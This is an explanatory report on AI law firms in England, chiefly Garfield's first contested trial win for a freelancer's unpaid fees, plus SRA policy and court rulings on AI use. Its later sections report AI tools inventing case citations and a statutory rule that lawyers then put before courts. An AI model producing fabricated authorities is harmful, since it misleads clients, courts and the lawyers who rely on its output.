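Under the SRA's supervision guide, updated in June 2026, a firm may direct litigation through a standard process as long as anything unusual goes to the supervisor. If the work is low-risk and standardised, the supervisor may need to see only a small sample, which must include work that nobody asked them to check. Small debt claims seem to fit well, but the SRA wrote these passages about human staff. On AI, it asks for "appropriate human review, scrutiny and professional judgement" and says an authorised person must keep ultimate responsibility. It does not specify how many documents that person must read, so it is unclear whether Young could lawfully move to sampling for claims drafted by an LLM.

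Reading every document may not be enough either. 中国新闻周刊 reports that Young sometimes spends only a few seconds on one. That is enough time to read a two-line reminder, but not a reply to a disputed defence.

### LawFairy and other new firms

LawFairy, which assesses whether people qualify for British visas, settlement and citizenship, was the second technology-only firm to win the SRA's approval. LawFairy (2026) announced the approval on 24 February 2026, although later articles in Legal Futures date the approval to 2025.

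Its founder, Raj Panasar, was a corporate partner at the law firm Hogan Lovells before he learnt to code. He wrote the immigration rules into an expert system, which charges £149 for a report on a person's eligibility. In Legal Futures' *Non-AI technology-only law firm authorised by SRA*, Panasar says the system needs no ongoing supervision because he tested it thousands of times with help from immigration lawyers. He says the SRA and the firm's insurers became comfortable with the system once they understood that the rules were built into it and that they could audit its decisions.

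The SRA told Thomas that it had approved LawFairy in the same way as any other law firm. Garfield had to show that it could control a technology that sometimes makes things up. LawFairy uses generative AI in its interface, but not to reach legal conclusions.

*First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm* (Rose, 2026) reports that LawFairy completed its first case for a consumer in autumn 2026. A Swiss man discovered that his immigration adviser had prepared his application under the wrong visa category. LawFairy's system identified the right one and put him in touch with a solicitor the same day. She found further problems, corrected the application and took it through to approval in September. Like Garfield's trial win, the case depended on a human lawyer for the last part of the work. LawFairy does not plan to give this kind of advice itself and refers clients to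 a panel of 12 law firms and a few individual solicitors.

Other new firms involve lawyers much more closely in the software's work. Conclusive Legal, which the SRA regulates, launched on 24 November 2026 and handles claims that are too large or complex for the small claims track. According to Legal Futures' *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval* (2026), AI writes the first drafts and a solicitor checks everything before it leaves the firm. A letter before claim starts at £795, including a half-hour call, compared with £7.50 at Garfield. The founder, Jessica Fitzgerald, says there is "no room" for hallucinations because the AI can use only trusted sources. In a test, the AI found 151 of 152 problems planted in a document, which is a good result, but the test did not measure how often it invents things.

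A firm can also avoid the approval process by not doing reserved work. Kyra Law drafts contracts and handles fundraising for start-ups, with AI doing much of the work and solicitors checking it. The SRA does not currently regulate Kyra Law, but the firm gained more than 150 clients between April and November 2026, according to *AI-native startup looking to "redesign how a law firm works"* (Rose, 2026).

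### Policy since the approval

The SRA has welcomed AI firms while becoming more worried about how ordinary solicitors use AI. Between July 2025 and July 2026 it received 42 reports of possible misuse, according to the Law Gazette. It issued its warning notice on 17 August 2026. The SRA is mainly concerned about false information in court papers and other documents, and about solicitors putting confidential material into public chatbots. Firms may enter client information into an AI system only if they have suitable safeguards, and they must make sure nobody trains a model on that information without permission. A solicitor who ignores the notice risks disciplinary action.

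The notice defines AI as technology that can produce outputs nobody has explicitly programmed. This covers the LLMs in Garfield's platform, but not its expert system or the one that reaches LawFairy's conclusions. The general rules on supervision and controls still apply to those expert systems. A mistake in one of their written rules can do as much harm as a mistake by an LLM.

Eleonora Dimitrova, a law graduate writing in Legal Futures' *SRA supervision and AI* (2026), expects the SRA to ask a firm under investigation not only whether somebody checked the documents, but also why it chose its system, which risks it identified beforehand and what it understood about where the data went. This is her prediction rather than SRA policy. If she is right, Garfield's two years of testing and its long application should help it, as long as it kept good records.

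The Legal Services Board is more concerned about people who use AI tools without any law firm involved. It published two research reports in June 2026. One was a review of 234 documents (Legal Services Board, 2026). The other was a survey of 1,000 adults in England and Wales, of whom 70% thought AI could make legal services easier to use and 64% expected it to make them more affordable (Solicitor News, *LSB warns of consumer protection gap in AI legal services*).

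The Legal Services Board's *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services* lists the protections people want from these tools: a minimum guarantee of accuracy, their consent before any step with serious consequences, human oversight at all times, compensation for harm, and protection of their safety and personal information. Garfield's clients have most of these protections because they approve each step, a solicitor is responsible for the work, the firm is insured, and confidentiality rules apply, but they have no published guarantee of accuracy. People who ask a general chatbot about an unpaid invoice may have only the protection of general consumer and data protection law, which Parliament did not design for AI legal advice.

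The government supports both kinds of service. In a response to a parliamentary committee, it named four companies that use AI to improve access to justice, according to *Government highlights unregulated firms aiding justice with AI* (Rose, 2026). One was LawFairy. The other three were unregulated: the divorce service amicable (which is setting up a regulated law firm), the employment service Valla, and Contend, whose AI assistant explains people's rights and helps them prepare legal documents.

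## The claim for unpaid fees, from first letter to judgment

Taquidir's claim, the first on Garfield's platform to reach trial, was harder than an ordinary unpaid-invoice claim because she had no written contract and the two sides gave different accounts of what they had agreed. The Law Gazette notes that the judgment is unpublished. Almost everything in the press comes from the winning side (Taquidir, her barrister Dominic Li and Garfield's founders). The reports differ on several points, including the size of the debt and the date of the decision.

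### An agreement in a bar

Taquidir advises hotels and restaurants on human resources. According to 中国新闻周刊, which interviewed her, she had been working under the name of a friend's business. Because they trusted each other, they had only an oral agreement. When the arrangement ended, the friend refused to pay her for the last two months. She said the worst part was feeling taken advantage of, and she thought he did not expect her to make a fuss.

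The agreement predated the unpaid work. According to One Essex Court, the group of barristers Li belongs to, it was made "some years earlier" at a bar in Kensington, west London.

Most reports call the debt unpaid fees. 中国新闻周刊 calls it wages, and Vioque (2026), in *AI Law Firm Wins First UK Case To Recover Freelancer's Fees*, calls it commissions. The label could matter because a monthly fee is normally due every month, while a commission depends on a result, such as filling a vacancy. Taquidir speaks of money owed "for work I had done", which sounds more like a fee.

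### From the first login to the counterclaim

Taquidir first tried to resolve the dispute out of court, according to Legal Cheek's *AI law firm wins court case in UK first* (2026). She also asked a lawyer friend, who warned her that the traditional route would be expensive and suggested Garfield.

She logged in for the first time in July 2025. The platform prompted her to say which invoices she was chasing, what she and the defendant had agreed, which parts were only oral and which she could prove with emails. She paid nothing at this stage. She told 中国新闻周刊 that she never felt embarrassed about having to ask the platform the same thing twice.

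Sorting the terms like this is a sensible way to start a claim based on a conversation. The claimant can produce the email if a term appears in one, but if the parties only discussed the term, somebody has to give evidence about what they said.

The platform drafted her letter before claim, but the defendant did not pay, and she started court proceedings in November 2025. Under the court rules, anyone who relies on an oral agreement should set out the words that created it and who spoke them to whom, when and where. Taquidir therefore had to commit early to one version of a conversation from years before. The defendant's lawyers could later compare that version with her witness statement and her answers in court, and use any differences to question her reliability.

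A law firm represented the defendant business at every stage, according to Solicitors Journal's *AI lawyer achieves historic court win*. The firm was from Manchester, according to *AI Wins a Court Case for the First Time*, the Ukrainian legal news site SUD.UA's summary of the Telegraph's report.

The business defended the claim and added a counterclaim. One Essex Court, Legal Futures and the Law Gazette do not say what the counterclaim was for or how much it was worth. In a statement quoted by Computer Weekly, Taquidir said she believed it was "intended to intimidate me". The judge later dismissed the counterclaim, which shows that the business failed to prove it but not why the business brought it.

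PYMNTS's *For $500, an AI Beat 2 Lawyers in UK Court*, which draws on the Financial Times, probably overstates the counterclaim's effect in saying that it forced the case to trial, because a defended claim goes to a hearing unless the parties settle. But the counterclaim did make it harder for Taquidir to back out. Before it, she could have dropped her claim and lost only what she had spent on it. Once it was made, the business could have continued its own claim against her even if she dropped hers.

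Legal Futures reports that Taquidir used the platform to analyse and answer the counterclaim and then draft the directions questionnaire. Few debtors had defended claims on the platform, so Garfield had little experience of this stage. The court would normally have referred the dispute to telephone mediation next. The press reports do not mention a mediation appointment, and if one took place, it did not produce a settlement.

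The court set the hearing for May 2026. She had started the claim in November, so she waited between 24 and 28 weeks, depending on the exact day, compared with the usual 41.

### What the judge had to decide

In English law an oral contract is usually as binding as a written one, but it is harder to prove. Taquidir had to persuade the judge that her account was probably true. According to One Essex Court, the parties disagreed about whether they had made an agreement and about its terms.

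Taquidir had to prove both that there was an agreement and that its terms were what she claimed. Two people can discuss work over a drink without committing to anything, or they can make a real agreement and later remember different prices or disagree about which tasks it covered. If the judge had accepted that there was an agreement but preferred the defendant's version of it, Taquidir could still have lost.

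The law on how people form a contract is well settled, so the lawyers probably had little to argue about except the facts. That suited Garfield, whose platform is not allowed to suggest case law. Without a written contract to start from, the judge had to work out what two people had said in a bar years earlier, using their memories, the other witnesses, and what the two had written and done since.

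The law in this case was straightforward, but the facts were much less so. PYMNTS describes the case as "a straightforward debt dispute", while Li called it "hard-fought".

### The evidence on each side

Under the standard directions, each side's documents would have been due by 30 April. 中国新闻周刊 reports that Taquidir's came to about 150 pages. They included WhatsApp messages, bank statements, invoices and forms, and ran from her first chat with the defendant to the last unfriendly email. The platform's advice had been to explain everything from beginning to end, because the judge would look at the evidence only on the day of the trial.

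The defendant, who had a law firm's help, submitted five pages. Taquidir found this more alarming than reassuring. The better she prepared, the more she suspected he was holding something back.

An invoice shows what she asked for and when, but she wrote it herself, so it is weak evidence of what the defendant had agreed to pay. A message in which he gave her a task or promised to pay would be much stronger. Bank statements could show that he had paid her for the earlier months, as the magazine's reference to the last two months suggests. Those payments would point to an agreement and, roughly, to its terms. The magazine does not quote any of the messages, so it is unclear which documents helped her most.

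The number of pages is a poor measure of a case. A single message in which Taquidir offered to work for free could have outweighed the rest of her evidence. Someone who denies making an agreement may also have few documents to show, because there would be no record of an agreement that was never made. Even so, five pages seems thin for a business that had worked with her and had to prove its own counterclaim.

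The platform also drafted four witness statements. One was presumably Taquidir's own, but the reports do not identify the other witnesses. Someone who was in the bar, or who heard the defendant discuss her pay, could have helped much more than a friend who only heard about the deal from Taquidir afterwards.

Seven witnesses took part in total, according to SUD.UA. If the four statements came from four different people who all gave evidence, the defendant had three witnesses.

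### The size of the debt and the interest on it

Legal Futures, the Law Gazette and Computer Weekly report an award of £7,000, and Solicitors Journal puts the debt at "approximately £7,000". 中国新闻周刊 says the defendant owed her £5,000. Interest alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because 8% a year on £5,000 is £400, and it would take five years to add £2,000.

The £455 court fee Taquidir paid to start her claim is consistent with either figure. It is the fee for a £7,000 debt, but a day's interest would have pushed a £5,000 debt into the same band. £7,000 is the more reliable figure for the award, because Garfield gave it when announcing the result and several publications reported it separately from the Chinese interview. The £5,000 may be only part of what she claimed, or it may be a mistake.

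Li noticed the error in the interest when he read the papers before the trial. He compared emailing Garfield for a correction to getting ChatGPT to fix its own mistake. 中国新闻周刊 does not say how large the error was, whether it made the interest too high or too low, or what caused it.

The basic sum is short. Suppose the debt was £7,000, the rate was 8% a year and the payment was 18 months late:

- Interest for one year: £7,000 × 0.08 = £560
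- Interest for one day: £560 ÷ 365 = £1.53
- Interest for 18 months: £560 × 1.5 = £840

The claimant would then ask for £7,840. This is simple interest, so each year's interest depends only on the original debt.

Most of the difficulty in calculating interest is choosing the right dates and rate. Stopping the calculation when Taquidir started her claim in November 2025 would leave out about six months of interest before the hearing, or £280. If she was owed two monthly payments of £3,500 and the platform treated both as due on the earlier date, it would add about £23 too much. The due date is harder to establish when the parties never wrote down their terms. Because she was a freelancer working for a business, the separate rules on late payment between businesses may have applied, which would change the rate.

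Any of these errors would be small compared with the debt, but a wrong figure would have made it easy for the defendant's lawyers to cast doubt on the rest of the papers. The reports do not say whether the £7,000 award included interest.

### The hearing on 14 May

The hearing on 14 May 2026 lasted three hours, with a barrister on each side, according to Computer Weekly. Garfield had instructed Li shortly beforehand, after Taquidir decided not to represent herself.

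Young wrote on LinkedIn that it "wasn't a simple small claim trial", contrasting it with a one-hour hearing where the judge gives a decision on the spot (quoted in Bar and Bench's *In a first, AI law firm helps HR consultant win trial*). The details support him, although he had an interest in making the win sound difficult. If all seven witnesses gave evidence, they had less than 26 minutes each on average, without allowing any time for the barristers' closing speeches.

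Li described one exchange from the cross-examination to 中国新闻周刊. The judge asked the defendant whether he was saying that Taquidir would do the work for free, and that this was the agreement they had made. The defendant said yes. Li said the question would look like a simple check on the defendant's case in writing, but he could hear from the judge's tone and pauses that she doubted the answer.

By the time he gave this answer, the defendant was accepting that he and Taquidir had some kind of agreement and disputing only whether it included payment. That is in tension with denying any agreement, although a defendant can deny an agreement and argue in the alternative that its terms were different. He was also asking the judge to believe that a consultant had agreed to work for nothing and then sent invoices. People sometimes work for free, as a favour to a friend or in the hope of paid work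 later, but a judge would want to know why. The exchange comes from Li's memory and was published in Chinese, so the exact words may have been different.

Li later wrote that "this was not a case that could be won on paper", according to The Independent's *AI lawyer wins UK court case in historic first* (2026). The documents could support Taquidir's account, but the judge had to decide whom to believe about the conversation in the bar.

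The judge did not comment on Garfield's involvement. Young told Legal Futures that the judge must have known, because the firm's name was "all over the court papers", and he took her silence as "a true compliment". Her silence may only mean that nobody had complained about the papers. She was deciding a contract dispute, and who drafted the documents made no difference to what the parties had agreed.

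### The judgment and what happened next

The judge reserved judgment, taking time to consider the case instead of deciding it at the end of the hearing. She then awarded Taquidir the full sum and dismissed the counterclaim.

It is unclear exactly when she ruled. PYMNTS, citing the Financial Times, says she ruled in May, while the Law Gazette places the award in early or mid-June. Either is possible with a reserved judgment. HRD's *She skipped the lawyer, used AI, and won her case. Now what?* (2026) gives the date as 22 June, but that was the Monday Garfield announced the win, so the magazine probably confused the two dates. Australasian Lawyer's *AI law firm wins at trial in a claimed world first* (2026), published on 23 June, says Garfield beat its opponents in open court "last week", which is more than a month too late for the hearing.

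Without the judgment, outsiders cannot tell why Taquidir won. The judge may have relied mainly on the WhatsApp messages or on a witness, or she may have found the defendant's story about free work implausible. The result is fairly certain, because both Garfield and One Essex Court have confirmed it. The comparison between 150 pages and five is less certain, because it comes from an interview with the winner and the press reports do not include the defendant's version.

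There is no public sign of an appeal. The law firm Slaughter and May found none about a week after the announcement, when the defendant may still have had time to appeal. Even if the judge ruled as late as 22 June, the 21-day deadline would have passed on 13 July unless the court extended it.

There is also no public confirmation that Taquidir has been paid. HRD writes that she "recovered" the £7,000 in full, and One Essex Court also says "recovered", but lawyers often use that word when a court has only ordered the other side to pay. The interview with her that 中国新闻周刊 published in August does not mention whether the money had arrived. If the business has not paid, she will have to apply for enforcement.

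## What the human lawyers did

Software drafted most of the documents in Taquidir's case, but at least two lawyers worked on her side. Dominic Li prepared for two days and argued the case in court. Philip Young found her a barrister and, by his own account, checks what the platform drafts before it goes out. Some news reports omitted Young's checking or denied it, which made the win sound more automatic than it was.

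### Whether a lawyer checked the documents

Legal Cheek reported that Garfield had won "without a single lawyer handling the pre-trial work". *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first* (Robbie, 2026), an article in the Australian magazine Lawyers Weekly, used almost the same words but replaced "handling" with "overseeing". That is a much bigger claim, because a solicitor who reads a witness statement drafted by software has overseen it even though he didn't write it. The law requires an authorised person to control the litigation, and Garfield would have had none if nobody had overseen the work.

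Young described a different practice throughout the case. At the launch in spring 2025 he said he was "checking everything before it goes out", according to Legal IT Insider's *UK regulator gives green light to tech-only law firm Garfield.Law*. In August, a month after Taquidir first logged in, a host on the American Arbitration Association podcast introduced him as the solicitor who reviews all the platform's outputs. Young said much the same in September, when the Mazur ruling came out. In April 2026, a month before the hearing, he told Thomas that a lawyer checks every document created with an LLM before the firm issues it. In August 2026 中国新闻周刊 reported that he still reviewed everything personally, although sometimes in seconds. He had always planned to move to checking a sample, but none of these accounts suggests that he had done so before the trial.

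A lawyer therefore very probably looked at Taquidir's letter, particulars and witness statements before they went out. The founders' statements in Robbie's article don't support the word "overseeing" either. Daniel Long says in it that the case "is not about gimmicks or replacing lawyers".

Legal Cheek's wording is more accurate, but lawyers handled some work before the trial. Young approached barristers' clerks to find an advocate. Li spent two days on the papers and had a mistake in the interest corrected.

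Outsiders cannot tell how carefully anyone checked the documents in this case. The evidence comes from Young and from people who interviewed him, and it describes his general practice, not how long he spent on Taquidir's witness statements or whether he changed anything in them. The one known mistake, a wrong interest figure, is a bad sign because it was still there when the papers reached Li. Taquidir had missed the error, and so had Young if he checked the figure.

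### What a few seconds can catch

Adults read roughly 240 words a minute, so in five seconds Young could read about 20 words. That might cover most of a polite reminder, but in a longer document he could only glance at a few places.

A glance can still be useful, because standard letters follow a fixed format and an experienced solicitor can go straight to the names, the sum and the deadline. The solicitor would probably notice a letter addressed to the creditor instead of the debtor, or a demand for £29,200 on an invoice for £2,920.

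He would miss any mistake that he could find only by opening another document or doing a calculation. For example, if the platform misread the due date on an invoice, the interest would be wrong but the letter would look normal.

Witness statements are harder still, because a statement can be fluent and consistent but include something the witness does not remember. The only way to find out is to compare it with the messages and ask the witness. In a dispute about a conversation in a bar, this mistake could lose the case, because the other side's barrister will question the witness on every line.

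中国新闻周刊 says the time Young takes depends on how complex the document is, so a few seconds on a reminder would not mean that he rushed Taquidir's statements. He probably had time to read them properly, because users started about 700 claims in the 15 months from the firm's launch in May 2025 to August 2026, or roughly two per working day, and debtors defended only about seven of them.

Visits to Garfield's website rose by 1,000% after the win, Young told the magazine. If the number of claims grew tenfold and each produced four documents, he would have about 80 to check every working day, which would take nearly seven hours at five minutes each. He would then have to hire more lawyers, read faster or check only a sample.

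### Young's case against the human reviewer

Young thinks the human check may soon do more harm than good. In an early 2026 episode of Garfield AI's *Litigating AI*, he says, "So now Garfield's checking me effectively." He says that a couple of times he suspected a mistake because a draft included something he had not seen. Each time, he reread the client's documents and found that the draft was drawing on a relevant point in small print that he had overlooked.

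He expects LLMs to eventually hallucinate far less often than people make mistakes. He thinks checking would then be unnecessary, and a tired or careless reviewer would be the weakest part of the process.

His guest was Olivia Dhein, who helps lawyers at Baker McKenzie use generative AI. She passed on figures from people who work on disclosure, the stage of a large case where lawyers search huge numbers of documents for the relevant ones. On a common accuracy scale from 0 to 1, the accepted standard for a first review is about 0.7, and AI models score between 0.7 and 0.9. She said the models did not yet beat more senior reviewers. These figures are second-hand and come from a different task. Dhein also pointed out that law firms have never measured how often their own people get things wrong, so they have nothing to compare the software with.

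Young's stories show that the platform can find things he misses, but not that clients would be better off without him. In both cases he questioned the draft, went back to the documents and confirmed that the draft was right. His check took some time but did no harm. Checking would be a risk if he introduced errors into correct drafts, or if clients read their documents less carefully because they knew a solicitor would also read them.

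A more likely problem is that he approves a bad draft because the previous hundred were good. Psychologists call this **automation bias**, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. People may follow a machine's bad advice or miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

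Most of that work predates LLMs, but a 2025 experiment by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues found a similar effect with them. Doctors in Pakistan trained to use AI diagnosed cases with an LLM's help, and those given some deliberately wrong advice did worse than those given correct advice. Young's 25 years of practice help him recognise a bad document when he reads it closely, but they do not guarantee that he will keep doing so.

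The consultancy BCG likewise argues of generative AI in business that "simply telling people to watch over the AI isn't a solution". It also warns that reviewers focus on whether an answer is accurate and often miss when the system is doing something it was not designed for. At Garfield, a reviewer might confirm every figure in a reply to a counterclaim without asking whether the dispute had become too complicated for the platform.

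Automation bias partly supports Young's view, because a check that people perform badly gives false reassurance. But it is also a reason to improve the check. A firm could put known mistakes into some drafts and count how many the reviewer finds. Young would have good reason to keep reading drafts if he caught nearly all of them. If he caught very few, clients would be relying on a safeguard that didn't work, and the firm would need a better one before it ended his review.

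### Dominic Li's work

Taquidir could have spoken for herself at the hearing, but English is not her first language and she worried about how she would come across, so she hired a barrister. Young knew One Essex Court from his years as a litigator in the City of London. He asked its clerks, who manage the barristers' work, for the names of junior members. Taquidir chose Li from the list and Garfield instructed him, Legal Futures reports.

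Li was a first-year tenant, meaning he had recently finished his training and become a permanent member of the group. According to his One Essex Court profile, *Dominic Li*, he qualified in 2024, has worked on a 23-day High Court trial involving a music company, and regularly appears alone in the county court. He told 中国新闻周刊 that his usual cases are worth at least £50 million and can last for years. He sets aside time for smaller cases because junior barristers rarely get to speak in the big ones.

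Garfield emailed him a PDF of 150 to 200 pages. He spent two days preparing for the three-hour hearing and charged less than £1,000 in total. He found the file more professional than he had expected and was particularly impressed by the detail in the witness statements, since a lawyer would normally need several conversations with each witness to write them. Apart from the interest, he noticed no mistakes in the documents, and he told Legal Cheek that they were "more than sufficient for the purposes of this trial".

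His praise is useful evidence because he had to rely on the documents in court, but it is the opinion of one barrister on the winning side about one case. The defendant's lawyers may have found weaknesses that he did not mention.

In court, Li questioned the defendant's side and then made closing submissions, in which a barrister draws the evidence together and argues for a particular result. He could outline both in advance, but had to adapt them to what the witnesses said. A witness might abandon part of the written defence, or give an answer that made his next questions pointless.

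Li believes AI cannot yet do this part of the job. He told 中国新闻周刊 that it cannot hear doubt in a judge's voice and rephrase the argument, or notice that an opposing witness is nervous. He gave the example of the judge's question about whether Taquidir had agreed to work for free.

He may be right, but Taquidir's case did not test his claim. Software has no right to address an English court, so Garfield could not have argued the case. Li also has an interest in the answer, because he earns his living from advocacy.

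### The dispute over who won

In a LinkedIn post after the trial, quoted by The Independent, Li wrote that Garfield's documents had given him "a solid foundation" but could not win the case on their own. He wrote that AI could now do "the heavy lifting of preparation", but a person still had to do the advocacy that wins a contested trial.

Several anonymous readers of Legal Cheek gave the software much less credit. One wrote that "an AI drafted some documents and a barrister won the case". Another thought Garfield won because it had hired a highly qualified barrister from a leading group for a small county court claim. A third concluded that barristers were safe for now and solicitors "less so".

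The law firm Foot Anstey writes in *Garfield AI's first court victory* that the case "was not autonomous litigation" and calls the decision to use a barrister a key element of Garfield's success. In the firm's view, the case matters mainly because of the low cost of preparing small claims, which may persuade more businesses to bring them.

Young accepts that Li was essential. He told Legal Futures that Garfield had taken the case "up to the front door of the court" and that Li did the rest. But he also said, "Without Garfield, this case would not have existed," because Taquidir could not afford lawyers. In his view, the software had created work for Li and the lawyers on the other side, and had given a junior barrister three hours of practice in front of a judge.

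Taquidir's account partly supports him. She said the process had seemed too stressful, expensive and slow, and that Garfield "made it possible for me to pursue the claim and keep going". But she could have brought the claim herself, as the small claims track allows, or used a general chatbot to help write the documents. She could evidently afford a lawyer for the hearing, but either could not afford one for the ten months of work before it or did not think it worth the money. Young's claim is plausible if it means that she would probably have given up without cheap help, but too strong if it means that only Garfield could have provided that help.

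Young is explaining why there was a trial at all, while the critics are explaining why Taquidir won it. Li would have had very little to work with without the documents. If Li had not represented her, Taquidir would have had to question the defendant herself, while the defendant had a barrister to question her. Neither fact shows how much the software or the advocacy contributed to the judge's decision. The defendant also had solicitors and a barrister, and lost. Taquidir may have won mainly because she was telling the truth about what she and the defendant had agreed.

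### In what sense it was a first

Garfield's supporters have described the case as a first in several ways, some easier to defend than others. In a LinkedIn post quoted by Bar and Bench, Young called it the first trial won by "an AI lawyer against human opposition, anywhere, ever". According to PYMNTS, he made the narrower claim to the Financial Times that it was the first trial won by an AI law firm. One Essex Court says more cautiously that it is "understood to be" the first time anyone has won a contested trial with help from a regulated AI law firm.

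One Essex Court's version is probably true, but Garfield had almost no competition. The SRA says Garfield was the first purely AI-based firm it had authorised, and Thomas reported in April 2026 that no other country had followed its approach. LawFairy, the second technology-only firm in England, does not take cases to trial. Garfield was therefore bound to be first once one of its clients won a contested hearing.

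A creditor can get a default judgment without a hearing, but to win at trial, Taquidir had to defeat a defence and a counterclaim in front of a judge, which is much harder.

Canadian Lawyer's *A British AI law firm just won a court case* (2026) repeats the claim that an AI law firm had beaten a "traditionally represented opponent" for the first time. This is accurate for the period before the hearing, when the platform prepared one side's documents and a human law firm prepared the other's. At the hearing, a barrister argued for each side. Young's phrase "against human opposition" is misleading because it suggests that only the other side had humans.

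People without lawyers had already used chatbots to win in court. Lynn White, a tenant in Long Beach, California, fell behind on payments for her mobile home and lost a jury trial over her eviction. She then represented herself using ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search service. Tangermann reports in *Woman Wins Court Case by Using ChatGPT as a Lawyer* that she overturned the eviction notice and avoided tens of thousands of dollars in penalties. Marcus quotes her in *The new public defender* comparing the experience to "having God up there responding to my questions".

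White won in 2025, months before Taquidir, so AI had helped someone win a court case before Garfield did. White's win was on appeal, so it does not disprove the claim about the first trial, and no regulated firm took responsibility for the chatbots' answers.

An Australian case ran at almost the same time as Taquidir's. Gregory Baker, who taught computing at Macquarie University in Sydney, wanted the university to recognise him as a permanent part-time employee instead of a casual one. He represented himself before the Fair Work Commission, Australia's employment tribunal, with help from ChatGPT Pro and Claude, and compared his chances to entering a triathlon on a penny-farthing. According to Australasian Lawyer's *Academic credits AI agents with assist in historic Fair Work Commission victory*, the university had an experienced employment barrister and a lawyer from an employers' association.

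The tribunal heard his case on 12 May 2026, two days before Taquidir's hearing, but did not rule in his favour until August, so Garfield's win came first. Monash Lens' *An ‘AI legal team’ has won its first case* quotes a newspaper's description of Baker as the first person known to have won a case alone using this technology, but that description does not account for White.

Baker relied on AI more heavily than Taquidir in some ways. He had no barrister, and he used AI for legal research, which Garfield's platform is not allowed to do. He told Information Age that his AI agents read hundreds of the tribunal's rulings and found useful comparisons. He had also trained them to check their own work.

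He is not a typical litigant, however. According to Monash Lens, he had a rare ability to manage AI agents and kept his argument to one narrow issue, whereas less expert users often produce long documents full of weak points. The tribunal is also designed for workers without lawyers. Silvapulle, Dieckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Hasta la vista, confidentiality*, say the result depended on the evidence, not on AI-generated material.

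An earlier "AI lawyer" was less successful. DoNotPay, an American online legal service, advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer". Joshua Browder founded it in 2015 to help drivers contest parking tickets. In early 2023 he planned to have an AI system tell a defendant, through an earpiece, what to say in traffic court. He dropped the idea, saying state bar officials had threatened him with prosecution.

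In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, accused DoNotPay of misleading its customers. It said the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer and had not employed lawyers to check the service's quality. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn past subscribers about the service's limits. The final order, in February 2025, bars the company from claiming that the service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. The order let DoNotPay stay in business, although Legal IT Insider wrote that regulators and lawsuits had shut down platforms such as DoNotPay.

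Garfield is in a stronger position because it has a regulator's approval and a solicitor who answers for its work. Young told the American Arbitration Association's podcast that, in the SRA's view, a product that works at least as well as a reasonably competent human is more than good enough. The FTC demanded evidence from DoNotPay for a similar comparison. One trial win, in which a barrister did the advocacy, is not enough to show that Garfield's platform meets that standard.

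## English court rules on documents written with AI

English courts let lawyers prepare documents with AI, and a lawyer who uses it responsibly does not normally have to tell the judge. But the lawyer is responsible for everything in the document, whoever or whatever drafted it. Judges explained what this involves in three cases where lawyers had given them false statements of the law.

### Ayinde: five cases that did not exist

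Frederick Ayinde took the London Borough of Haringey to court because it had not housed him while it reviewed a decision on his homelessness application. His barrister, Sarah Forey, was still in training. Her written grounds cited five cases that did not exist. One of them, *El Gendi*, had the reference number of a real case about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the law required the council to house him during the review, although the law said only that the council "may" do so.

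The council's solicitor found the problem when he tried to look up the cases. He asked for copies, and Ayinde's lawyers replied that these were "cosmetic errors" they did not have to explain. A High Court judge ordered Forey and the law centre that had instructed her to pay the council £2,000 each.

Two senior judges, Sharp and Johnson, then considered whether to start contempt proceedings against Forey. In *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), they wrote that she had either deliberately invented the cases or used AI and falsely denied it. Either would be contempt of court, which carries up to two years in prison. They decided against proceedings, partly because she was so junior and others might have failed to supervise her, but they referred her and the law centre's solicitor to their regulators.

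The same judgment covers an £89.4 million claim against Qatar National Bank. The claimant did his own legal research with AI and other online tools, and his solicitor relied on it without checking. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist, including one attributed to the judge who was reading the citations.

Sharp and Johnson held that lawyers must check AI research against an authoritative source, such as the government's legislation website or the National Archives' database of judgments. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's research.

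### Munir: a solicitor who did not check

Fiza Munir, a student from Pakistan, challenged the Home Office's refusal to let her stay in the UK. The judge who read her case could not find several of the decisions it cited. He recognised one name because he had written that decision himself, but it did not support the point it was cited for, and the citation gave the wrong court.

Her solicitor, Zubair Rasheed, blamed a part-time trainee, who turned out to be his brother. Rasheed had not checked the document. He said his staff could not use AI, although anyone who can search Google has access to it. The tribunal referred him to the SRA. In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, Lindsley, Keith and Blundell (2026) wrote that a supervisor who lets a junior's fake cases through is likely to be more culpable than a lawyer who fails to check their own work.

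The tribunal also changed its claim form for judicial review, the procedure for challenging official decisions. A lawyer must now sign a statement that every case cited exists, can be found using the reference given, and supports the point it is cited for.

In a second case decided at the same time, an immigration adviser admitted pasting Home Office letters and client emails into ChatGPT. The tribunal said this puts the material in the public domain, breaches confidentiality and waives legal privilege, which is the client's right to keep legal communications private. It considered closed tools, such as Microsoft Copilot, free of these risks.

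### Cork v Smith: an invented rule and a misleading explanation

On 18 May 2026, four days after Taquidir's trial, a High Court judge held a hearing about two letters from the law firm Pinsent Masons. The firm had made a routine application to transfer an insolvency practitioner's cases to a colleague. The judge had asked what power he had to release the practitioner from liability for companies in liquidation. The firm's first letter set out the text of an insolvency rule that gave him that power.

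Mullen (2026), in *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith*, says he was surprised that he had never noticed such a clear rule. He looked it up and found that the real paragraph was about who may apply. When he asked for an explanation, the firm replied that the words were a summary and not a quotation, which was also untrue.

The firm's records contained 59 pages of exchanges between a junior solicitor and an AI program. The program had invented the rule, but its answers included repeated warnings to check the wording on the government's legislation website. The solicitor removed the quotation marks and sent the letter. The partner in charge had already approved it without looking up the rule. A senior associate then gave it only a cursory review because the partner had seen it. Neither knew that the junior had used AI.

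The judge publicly criticised the firm and the two supervisors. He left the investigation to the SRA, to which the firm had already reported itself, and decided that contempt proceedings against the junior would be disproportionate. Mullen added that if the firm had admitted the truth and apologised after his query, he might only have made sure it covered its clients' extra costs.

Courts also scrutinise the use of AI in small claims. Grimshaw (2026), in *Transcript of judgment re contempt M00DD215*, describes a separate hearing he called to examine solicitors' use of AI while preparing an appeal in a small claim about the return of goods.

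### Which of these errors Garfield avoids

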